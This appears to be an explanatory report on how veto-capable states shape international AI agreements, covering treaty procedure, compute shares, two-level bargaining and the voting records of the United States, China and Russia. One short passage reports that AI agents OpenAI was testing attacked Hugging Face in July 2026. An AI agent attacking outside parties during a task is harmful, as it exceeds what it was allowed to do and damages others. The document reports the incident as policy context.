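# Designing international AI agreements around the demands of states that can block them

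## How a state can block an AI agreement

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments promise one another to do or not do certain things with AI, such as assessing a system's risks before a ministry uses it or keeping the training of new models below a set size. No world legislature can impose these promises, so each one needs the consent of the governments that will carry it out. An agreement's blocking states, also called veto-capable states, are the few governments that can prevent it by withholding consent or make it largely ineffective by staying out. They differ from one agreement to the next.

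A state can block part of an agreement even if it has no vote. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI, the United States took part in the talks as a non-voting observer. It made clear from the start that it could not accept binding rules for private companies. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) recounts that the United States succeeded, and each state that joins chooses whether and how to apply the treaty's obligations to companies.

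### From mandate to entry into force

Treaties are made in a fixed order of steps, and a state can block at any of them. The first step is a mandate, the decision that sets what a negotiating body may produce, by when and under what rule. The Council of Europe took almost three years to agree on a mandate for its AI treaty. Its member governments set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI made sense, and the committee's feasibility study of December 2020 favoured a binding one. In June 2022 the Committee of Ministers, where those governments take their decisions, instructed a successor committee to negotiate it. Delegates worked on the text from a first public draft in February 2023 to a final one in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty that May, which fixed its wording but did not bind any state.

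Governments then sign the treaty to declare that they intend to join. Until they join, signing commits them to little more than not undermining it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the early signatories. A state gives its final consent to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty. Most constitutions give parliament a say in ratification, and in the United States a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Even a state that has ratified is not bound until the treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications. The Framework Convention needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

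International law also regulates leaving a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) sets out the rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, a state generally may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state that negotiates an easy exit in effect keeps its power to block the agreement later.

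All this applies to texts that bind states under international law. Many AI texts are only political commitments, and negotiators call this a difference in legal force. The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have the support of its 38 members, ten other states and the EU. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI applies to 194 members. Neither text needs ratification or has a means of enforcement. A state cannot block such a text by refusing to ratify it, but every state makes a weaker promise.

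An agreement's scope is the actors, systems and uses it covers. A carve-out is an explicit exclusion from that scope, such as the Framework Convention's exclusion for national security. An agreement can also stop short of a carve-out by letting each state decide whether a duty applies to it. Under an opt-in, such as the American formula on companies, a duty applies only if a state chooses it, and under an opt-out it applies unless the state excludes itself.

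An agreement's depth is how far it requires states to change what they would otherwise do. Its breadth is how many states take part, weighted where it matters by their share of the regulated activity. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) treats the two as a trade-off that every multilateral agreement faces. A strictly worded treaty can still be shallow for a state that would meet its terms anyway. EU officials knew that anyone who complied with the EU's AI Act would also satisfy the Framework Convention, so a treaty as strict as the AI Act would have been shallow for the EU, but it would have required large changes from the United States. Because depth varies from state to state, governments refuse to compromise on different clauses. They also care about verification, the means by which parties check whether others are keeping a commitment,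 since few governments will restrain themselves based only on a rival's promise.

### Four ways to block

A formal veto comes from a body's rules, most commonly the consensus rule, under which the body adopts a decision only if no participating state objects. A state that dislikes a text can still let it through by staying silent. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator) use this rule, and the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, follows it in practice. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The G7 rejected it in 2019, as Cihon and colleagues note, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

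The other well-known formal veto belongs to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any one of them can defeat a substantive decision by voting against it. An AI treaty may rely on the Council for enforcement even though states negotiate it elsewhere. Finke describes sanctions or escalation to the Council as what a state that breaks an international agreement can ordinarily expect. If an AI agreement relied on Council sanctions, the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves. Formal vetoes can therefore appear both in the forum's rules of procedure and in the draft agreement's articles on enforcement and amendment, where they are easier to overlook.

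A state can also allow the text to be adopted and then refuse to ratify it. For most treaties, this only keeps that state out. It amounts to a veto where the entry-into-force rule lists the state by name, as the 1996 nuclear test ban does with 44 states, or sets a threshold that the others cannot reach without it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had such a threshold. It needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, declined to ratify. The others could still reach the threshold, but only with Russia, which had about 17 per cent and so gained a veto that the drafters had not given it. Russia did not ratify until late 2004. Cihon and colleagues count three years of negotiation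 and another eight before the protocol entered into force.

The easiest veto to find is one created by a treaty's entry-into-force article, because the article shows whether the treaty could start without a given state. No single state can block the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI this way, since any five states can bring it into force as long as at least three are Council of Europe members.

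A refusal is harder to spot when negotiators weaken an agreement in advance to avoid it. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected opposition in the US Senate. According to Cihon and colleagues, they therefore settled on a system of pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the American executive could approve on its own. The weaker text applied to all the other parties too. A list of blocking states that covers only foreign ministries will miss this kind of veto, because it was held by a legislature that took no part in the talks.

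A state can use procedural objections to stop talks before they reach the substance. Where a body needs consensus to adopt its agenda, one objection can keep a session from formally starting. Russia has raised procedural objections in the autonomous weapons talks. States can also use procedure to exclude observers. In the Council of Europe, an organisation without recognised status had to pass a review and then gain the consensus of the member states, so any one of 46 governments could exclude a critic. Hoxtell thinks this rule probably reduced the presence of civil society and companies.

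Delay alone is weak evidence of obstruction, though. Officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, deliberately delayed the treaty talks in 2022 until the EU's governments gave them a negotiating mandate that November, and substantive bargaining began only in the spring of 2023. The Commission wanted a treaty that would not conflict with the AI Act, which was still going through the EU's legislature. A better sign of obstruction is a delegation that repeatedly contests agendas, participants and the status of documents across sessions and never proposes a text of its own.

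The United States used none of these methods on the question of companies. It had no vote, and the treaty could enter into force without it. But it had a de facto veto, meaning it could block a decision because it was indispensable, even though it had no right to stop it. The Commission and many EU governments had decided that broad participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The EU's preferred rule, which would have covered companies unless a state opted out, risked driving away the United States and the United Kingdom. European companies would have to obey the AI Act whatever the treaty contained, so without the United States the treaty would probably have added little to what Europe was already doing.

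The United States therefore had leverage partly because the Europeans wanted a treaty that extended beyond Europe. Otherwise, they could have set aside the American demand and continued drafting. To recognise a de facto veto, one has to know what the other parties are trying to achieve and how much of the regulated activity the state controls.

### Who holds the computing power and the models

Many proposals would regulate the building of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Building them takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so a state's importance is usually measured by its share of computing power, or compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) gave the United States about 75 per cent of the total performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these figures, gives the same shares for May 2025.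 The Chinese estimate is the less reliable of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, uses Epoch's data and warns readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page has a newer estimate, from October 2026, of where the world's AI chips have ended up, based on customs records and domestic production data. By that estimate, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose from 60 to 63 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024 to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that passes on Epoch's yearly figures. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18 per cent according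 to a Taiwanese press report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, but it relies more heavily on weaker chips.

The drop from 15 to 10 per cent is not evidence of a Chinese decline, because Pilz and colleagues added up the supercomputers they knew of, while the newer count tracks chip deliveries over four and a half years. Neither count shows how much compute Chinese developers can really use. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a common unit based on an Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Washington has recently tightened its rules on this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Estimates of the overall ratio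 therefore differ. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the United States at roughly 16 times China's computing power, more than double the 7 to 1 that Epoch's shares imply. The United States is clearly ahead of China, and Epoch places both far ahead of everyone else.

The United States probably cannot remove China's veto soon by cutting off its chip supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least in rated performance. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but Chinese developers have stayed much closer to the frontier than their share of compute would suggest.

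An August 2026 chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Finke assumes that China trails the United States by about seven months. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, based on comparisons across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that the gap may grow to nine months as Washington closes the rental loophole and American companies make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

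Bloomberg Intelligence found a much narrower lead on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks. In October 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 3 per cent (81.1 points against 83.4), down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). However, only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese, and Tom's Hardware found a wider gap on another composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47. A negotiator needs to know how long the lead is in time, and a two-point difference on one test is a poor guide to that. The estimates in months rest on broader comparisons and agree on a lead of half a year or slightly more.

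### Why the commitment decides who is indispensable

An agreement to limit frontier AI training needs both the United States and China, because developers elsewhere are further behind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development halted until it is safe. Their text prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the total number of calculations used to train a model) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up.

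Their draft also makes the United States and China the first members of an executive council that can govern the agreement and add other members. This would give the two countries' de facto veto a basis in the rules. The stated justification is that this reflects where power lies, which is fair, but the arrangement would outlast that justification if a third country caught up.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that democracies can voluntarily slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the size of the lead governs the decision. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes that the obstacle is less China's capability than American anxiety about it. If so,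 a wider lead will not make the US more willing to slow down. Negotiators therefore have to account for the veto that Washington believes China has, as well as the veto that capability benchmarks suggest it has.

States outside a training limit can also undo it after it has entered into force. Under narrow conditions, the Vienna Convention allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances as a ground for leaving. Finke thinks one likely trigger would be a non-signatory with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have.

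A clause on tracking new chips would add to the list of indispensable parties. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Scher and colleagues rely on this concentration to keep new chips from going untracked. The authorities in Taiwan would therefore have to cooperate, but they may not be able to sign the treaty, because they have no seat at the United Nations and China claims the island as its own.

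Duties on companies depend largely on the United States, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Rules on how governments themselves use AI depend less on any one state. A state that checks how an algorithm treats benefit claimants before using it protects its own residents whether or not Washington or Beijing does the same. More members would give the norm more weight, but it would still be useful without any one of them. This fits what happened in the Council of Europe, where the United States accepted duties on public bodies but resisted them for companies. The United States also wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, but the EU and others refused, and those uses were carved out. Each side's veto applied to particular clauses more than to the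 treaty as a whole.

Rules on weapons need the participation of the armies that would field them. Computing power matters less here, since an autonomous drone does not need a frontier model. Russia barely appears in counts of frontier training, yet a limit on autonomous weapons that leaves Russia out does not restrain one of the world's largest militaries. The states an agreement most needs also tend to have the most to give up. Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that the leaders in AI include powerful states that may be the most averse to global rules, and that had already resisted rules on anti-personnel mines and cyberwarfare.

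### Listing the blocking states

The procedure that follows from this is short, and a negotiator can do it on one sheet of paper before the first session. Split the draft into clauses. For each clause, list the states that carry out the regulated activity, those with a right to object, those whose ratification the treaty needs in order to start, and those able to stall the meetings. Name the kind of veto each one holds. Then ask what the clause would achieve without that state, in months or percentages if possible. For an imaginary treaty with five clauses the result might look like this:

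| Clause | Who can block it | Kind of veto | What it achieves without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the size of training runs | United States, China | De facto | About six months' delay if only the United States stops |
| Register of new AI chips | United States, China, the authorities in Taiwan | De facto | A register with its largest entries missing |
| Duties on AI companies | United States | De facto | Rules for the owners of less than a third of AI compute |
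| Limits on governments' own use of AI | No single state | None | Full effect inside each state that joins |
| Security Council sanctions for violations | The five permanent members | Formal | No sanctions on a permanent member or a state it protects |

If the forum works by consensus, every participant also has a formal veto over all five clauses at adoption, including states with little or no AI industry. Changing the forum can remove this formal veto but not the de facto vetoes, which come from a state's control over chips, companies and armies.

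Filling in the last column requires the most honesty, because governments have strong reason to exaggerate how much an agreement depends on them. If a clause would still achieve most of its purpose without a state, the others can treat that state's demand as a preference and weigh it like any other. If the clause would fail without that state, they have to find out its walk-away point, meaning the least favourable terms it would still prefer to no agreement.

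## Finding out what the blocking state will accept

Governments rarely reveal the least they would accept, because the other side would then have no reason to offer more. Negotiators have to estimate it, starting with what the state can expect if the talks fail. A government that would do well without an agreement can refuse almost any offer. They then list everyone whose approval the government needs and ask whether each would prefer the draft to no agreement, since someone who dislikes the draft may still prefer it to nothing. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the example of a congresswoman who supported a tax bill in 1986 despite her worries about it, because the only alternative was no tax reform.

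### A negotiator at two tables

The political scientist Putnam compared diplomacy to a game that each leader plays at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the leader's own legislators, ministries, parties and interest groups. A state's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that would win a yes-or-no vote at home. Governments can conclude an agreement only if it falls inside every participating state's win-set.

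Approval includes any decision at home that the agreement needs in order to work, not just a vote in parliament. Trade unions, for example, can defeat a deal between their government and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme. Governments that aren't democratic can need approval too. In 1930, for instance, the Japanese military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

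Suppose two governments are discussing how many months' notice a company must give before it starts a very large training run. The first wants a long period and would accept no less than three months. The second wants a short one, and its legislature would approve anything up to eight. They could agree on any period from three to eight months. If the second government needs a larger majority, and that majority would approve no more than four months, the range shrinks to between three and four, which suits the second government. If it needs near unanimity and can get approval for only two months, no deal is possible.

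A small win-set is both a real limit and a bargaining advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions is in a strong position. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The warning was true, and it helped him resist further concessions.

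A small win-set also makes it more likely that a government will sign an agreement it cannot carry out. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from cheating. Inspectors may catch a government that cheats, but they cannot stop a legislature from rejecting the agreement. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the other governments worried less about President Carter's honesty than about whether he could win domestic approval for his energy promises.

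Divisions within a country can make an agreement easier to reach. If 45 per cent of a legislature would accept only agreement A, another 45 per cent only agreement B, and the remaining 10 per cent either one, then either agreement would pass with 55 per cent. If 90 per cent would accept only A, B would fail. The Bonn summit succeeded partly because of such divisions. Germany promised more public spending, Japan faster growth and the United States an end to its controls on domestic oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to get it. Putnam concludes that neither the pressure nor the minority would have been enough alone.

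Foreign advocates of limits on AI would also find some allies in Washington. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, the American broadcaster VOA reported. Ansari is only one representative, but a foreign negotiator should know who such allies are and which concession would win over their undecided colleagues. Putnam argues that a concession's value depends on how much it improves the chance of approval. A small benefit for a wavering senator helps more than a large one for a group that already supports the deal.

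### What an American negotiator can promise

Treaties need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can always stop one. No party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need votes from both parties. The Senate can also announce its limits during talks, as it did in a 1997 vote on climate. Putnam thinks the two-thirds rule strengthens American negotiators but makes other governments warier of dealing with them.

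Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by concluding an executive agreement, which also binds the United States under international law. Some executive agreements rest on a law that both houses of Congress pass by ordinary majorities. Others rest on the president's own constitutional powers, but a president generally needs authority from a statute to impose duties on companies. A more modest option is to promise only what existing law permits.

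The Biden administration was in this last position during the Council of Europe talks. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and according to Hoxtell, the administration could use only executive orders and other tools within existing law. Its negotiators did not want to get ahead of Congress, so they favoured high-level principles. In Putnam's terms, their win-set included duties on federal agencies, which a president can direct, and probably excluded direct duties on companies.

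A partner also has to consider how long an American promise will last. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office and can usually leave an executive agreement without asking Congress. Even a treaty may not last, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote.

In negotiations, a president could probably also offer more chip export licences without new legislation. The United States already licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, as VOA notes. Congress can make American promises more credible. After it refused to carry out a customs concession that American negotiators had made in 1960s trade talks, it guaranteed in a 1974 trade law that it would vote on future deals as a whole, without amendments. Other governments could ask for a similar guarantee before they make concessions to Washington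 on AI.

Putnam's basic model assumes that the chief negotiator has no preferences of his own and only wants a deal that will pass at home. This assumption does not hold for the United States in 2026, because the president himself opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. Counting the senators in favor would overstate the chance of an agreement, because the Senate never votes on a treaty that the president refuses to sign.

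### What the three states have signed and refused

A government's past decisions are better evidence than its speeches of what it will accept. The table below covers the main international texts on AI since 2023, except the Council of Europe's treaty. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

The United Nations has published official vote counts for December 2025, in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and for February 2026, in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Indian government has published the list of states that endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The table relies on Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* for the two UN resolutions of 2024, and on 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию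 об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) for the committee vote of November 2026. A delegation should check every entry marked "No" against the organisers' list or the vote record before relying on it.

| Date | Text | United States | China | Russia | Official list or vote record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to action, military AI summit, The Hague | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | No |
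| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | No |
| Nov 2023 | Political declaration on responsible military use of AI | Led | Did not sign | Did not sign | No |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored | Joined consensus | No, Asharq Al-Awsat |
| May 2024 | Seoul AI summit statements | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | No |
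| July 2024 | UN resolution on access to AI | Joined consensus | Led | Joined consensus | No, Asharq Al-Awsat |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for action, military AI summit, Seoul | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | No |
| Feb 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | Refused | Signed | Did not sign | No |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution creating the scientific panel and global dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Adopted without a vote | Adopted without a vote | No |
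| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on military AI (167–5, 5 abstentions) | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Against | Yes, United Nations |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (164–6, 7 abstentions) | Against | Abstained | Against | Yes, United Nations |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (118–9, 44 abstentions) | Against | Not against | Against | Yes, United Nations |
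| Feb 2026 | Declaration, military AI summit, A Coruña | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | No |
| Feb 2026 | Appointment of the UN scientific panel (117–2, 2 abstentions) | Against | For | For | Yes, United Nations |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes, AI Impact Summit |
| Nov 2026 | Russian resolution on the UN panel and dialogue, committee stage (79–57) | Objected | For | Led | No, 72news.ru and EconoTimes |

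States turned down texts that would not have bound them, so legal force alone cannot explain the refusals. They may have worried about what the texts would lead to. For example, the autonomous weapons resolution of December 2025 called on states to finish the elements of a future instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which gives a government that does not want those negotiations a reason to vote no.

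The American decisions of February 2026 are the best evidence of a state objecting to the forum. On 12 February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, and it has no power to regulate. The American delegate still objected that the panel and the associated Global Dialogue on AI Governance went far beyond the UN's mandate. She said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

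Little more than a week later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration along with China and Russia. The declaration was easier to endorse because it describes nearly all its initiatives as voluntary and promises to respect national sovereignty. The headline of MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) also highlights its voluntary nature. Together, the two decisions suggest that Washington objects to UN authority over AI, but they do not prove that it would accept a demanding text elsewhere.

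Russia objects mainly to content. It voted against all three military resolutions in December 2025 and for the scientific panel two months later. In November 2026 it sponsored its own resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue, which leaves out military uses. 72news.ru reports that Russia's ambassador to the UN sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI.

China voted against none of the UN texts in the table, though it abstained on autonomous weapons. It stayed out of several texts drafted by smaller groups of states. This fits the view of its ambassador, Fu Cong, who in 2024 called the UN the most representative and inclusive forum for AI governance, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. But China also signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, so it evidently does not insist on the UN.

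The vote on Russia's resolution is harder to interpret. Western governments opposed it even though most of them had supported the same panel in February. A Russian diplomat quoted in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) attributed their opposition to the resolution's passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. That is the sponsor's account, and some of these governments may simply not have wanted to support a Russian initiative. The number of abstentions is also uncertain, with Russian reports giving 42 and EconoTimes 47. The General Assembly is due to vote on the resolution in December.

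### Telling a firm limit from an opening position

Four tests help distinguish a limit a state will not cross from a demand it expects to trade away. None is conclusive, and their results sometimes conflict.

**Is the demand fixed in domestic law?** The two-thirds rule for treaties is in the Constitution, and no American negotiator can waive it. The reluctance to accept duties on companies was less firmly fixed. No law forbade such duties, and although the administration lacked a law that would let it deliver them, Congress could have passed one. The vote against the UN panel reflected policy, which a president can change without Congress.

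**Did the position survive a change of government?** The United States has resisted binding rules for companies under both the Biden administration and the second Trump administration. Its opposition to UN work on AI is newer. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with 123 co-sponsors, and later that year it voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. It voted against the next one in December 2025. This suggests the objection to the UN is specific to the current administration and a later one might drop it. The objection still constrains anyone who wants an American signature before January 2029. China and Russia have not changed leaders since 2023, so the only check available for them is whether a position stays the same across subjects and years.

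**Does the state accept the same duty elsewhere?** In December 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. If his account is right, Washington can accept human control in principle and objects to something else, such as the forum or the precise wording. But VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, and a spoken understanding is much easier to reinterpret than a resolution. France and the United Kingdom also voted against the resolution, so American hostility to the UN cannot fully explain the opposition to it. Russia's refusal to accept new limits on military AI looks firmer, because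 Russia voted against all three military resolutions and then excluded military uses from its own text.

A government that says what it wants in return for an agreement has shown that it is willing to bargain. In 2024 Fu asked Washington to drop its planned curbs on investment in Chinese AI, and in February 2026 China asked the new UN panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. These requests suggest what China might want in exchange for accepting limits. The United States offered the UN no such exchange in February. It said it would work with like-minded countries instead, which suggests that it expected to lose little by having no UN agreement.

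Negotiators should usually design the agreement around a demand that passes the first two tests. If the state accepts the duty elsewhere or asks for something in return, they have a reason to keep pushing for it to accept the duty here.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

A state's walk-away point can move when the consequences of having no agreement change. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack the following month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An incident like this could make governments more willing to accept an agreement, because it makes the dangers of not having one harder to dismiss.

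The United States continued to reject global rules for AI. In February it said that it would do all it could to accelerate AI and would not cede authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. In September, its representative at the UN Security Council again rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews. Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there. In November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

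American statements about the dangers changed somewhat. In Shenzhen Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". By then his government had agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Bessent was describing the understanding on military decisions. The US seems to have become more willing to discuss particular dangers with its main rival, but no more willing to accept a general slowdown or a world regulator. Trump and Xi were also negotiating about trade and other matters at the time, so the incidents may not fully explain the change.

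China moved toward safety. In February its UN delegate stressed help for developing countries, but in September its representative called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety. The occasion may explain some of the difference, since the February meeting was about the panel's work and the September one was about international security. It is also easier for a country that is behind to call for restrictions, because a common limit would hold back the leader more. A negotiator would learn more by asking China what ceiling it would accept on its own training runs and which inspectors it would let in.

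The November vote also shows that China had not given up its older demands. It supported the Russian resolution, which calls for wider access to AI for developing countries. If China requires wider access, it may reject an agreement that offers only restrictions, even though it says it wants restrictions.

### Bluffing

Negotiators have good reason to understate what their side can accept. They know their own domestic politics better than foreigners do, so these claims are hard to check. Putnam reports that governments generally misjudge each other's domestic politics, and that they were usually wrong even in the successful talks at Bonn. The most useful claim for a negotiator is that the deal on the table will certainly pass at home but that anything slightly better for the other side will fail. Carter made this claim in 1978, when he convinced the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that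 ending oil price controls immediately was impossible but that ending them by 1981 was feasible.

One way to find out is to talk to the people who will decide. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit, so the Germans could hear about the obstacle from a legislator. Foreign governments can also approach legislators on their own initiative. In 1977 an IMF negotiator talked directly with Italian unions and left-wing leaders, then rewrote a proposal to emphasise investment without dropping its short-term demands. A government drafting an AI agreement could sound out Senate committees and the large AI companies in the same way. A leader's claim that Congress would never approve a clause is weaker if the relevant senators say they might approve it.

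China and Russia are less able than democracies to claim convincingly that domestic opposition rules out a concession. Putnam argues that this is true of entrenched dictatorships in general, because they have more freedom to make agreements. Outsiders know little about how the Chinese military or the security ministries influence decisions, so comparing what Chinese officials say at the UN with what they accept in smaller meetings is probably a better way to find out what China will accept than asking who in Beijing would object.

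Another counter-move is to offer two drafts at once, one with the disputed clause and a benefit the state wants, and one with neither. A state that chooses the first has shown that it will accept the clause in return for the benefit. The other side can also express doubt that the state will deliver on the agreement and ask for more generous terms to compensate for the risk. Putnam notes that governments have an incentive to feign this doubt, so it may also be a bluff.

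Treating a state's stated limit as a bluff is dangerous if the limit is real. In the worst case, the state signs, its legislature refuses to ratify, and the other states have spent years on a treaty that never takes effect. A bluff can also become a real limit, because a leader who rallies voters against foreign rules to look tough in the talks may find that those voters will not accept a compromise later. Trump's speeches against global regulation may be making the senators whose votes a treaty would need less willing to compromise.

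### Principle or tactics

The American position seems sincere. Only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing the UN panel, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, and the United States gained nothing obvious from its vote. Since February it has given the same reason, that international bodies should not have authority over AI, and signing a voluntary declaration in New Delhi was consistent with that. China has also been consistent, having argued for a central UN role since at least 2024, as has Russia in its votes on military AI.

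But each principle also suits the state that holds it. The United States leads in AI and has the most to lose from common limits. At the UN, Fu accused some major powers of opposing global rules to keep their technological superiority through monopoly. China is behind and would benefit from rules that slow the leader and spread the technology. Russia, which has little civilian AI to give away and a large army to equip, wants to share civilian AI and leave military AI unrestricted.

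A negotiator can't tell from a government's statements which motive matters more, because a sincere government and a calculating one would say the same things, but can usually manage without knowing. Moving a clause to another forum is an easy way to test whether the American objection is to UN authority. If Washington then finds a new objection to the same duty, the forum probably wasn't the main problem. On the evidence so far, it would be reasonable to keep the UN's authority out of any text that needs an American signature soon, and to treat whether Washington objects to particular duties as an open question until it has refused them in a forum it likes.

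## Weighing stronger commitments against wider participation

Once negotiators have a rough idea of what a blocking state will accept, they must decide whether to offer it. A text that suits the most reluctant state is usually weaker than the one the other states would write on their own, but a stronger text may lose the state that carries out most of the regulated activity. Scholars have argued about this choice between depth (stronger commitments) and breadth (wider participation) for more than forty years, mostly over treaties on fish, pollution, trade and weapons. The choice is hardest when every party must accept the same duty, but negotiators can often set different duties for different parties.

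### Why the least willing state sets the terms

The pessimistic view comes from a 1980 book on North-East Atlantic fisheries by the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal. He argued that if a rule needs the consent of every significant party, and the parties consider nothing but the rule itself, they will adopt only what is "acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He called this the law of the least ambitious programme.

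Suppose five governments would accept cuts of at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent in some harmful activity. At least one of them would reject any proposal above 10 per cent, so under a consensus rule they agree on 10, although the average government would have accepted 30.

Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, explain that the law assumes that decisions need everyone's consent, that governments choose by comparing expected consequences, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal accepted that payments and pressure can change a reluctant party's mind. For example, in the 1980s the United Kingdom was the least willing member in European talks on pollution from large combustion plants. The other governments compensated its allies until it stood alone, and it gave in. In 1998 Underdal also narrowed the law to pivotal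 parties, the ones an agreement cannot do without.

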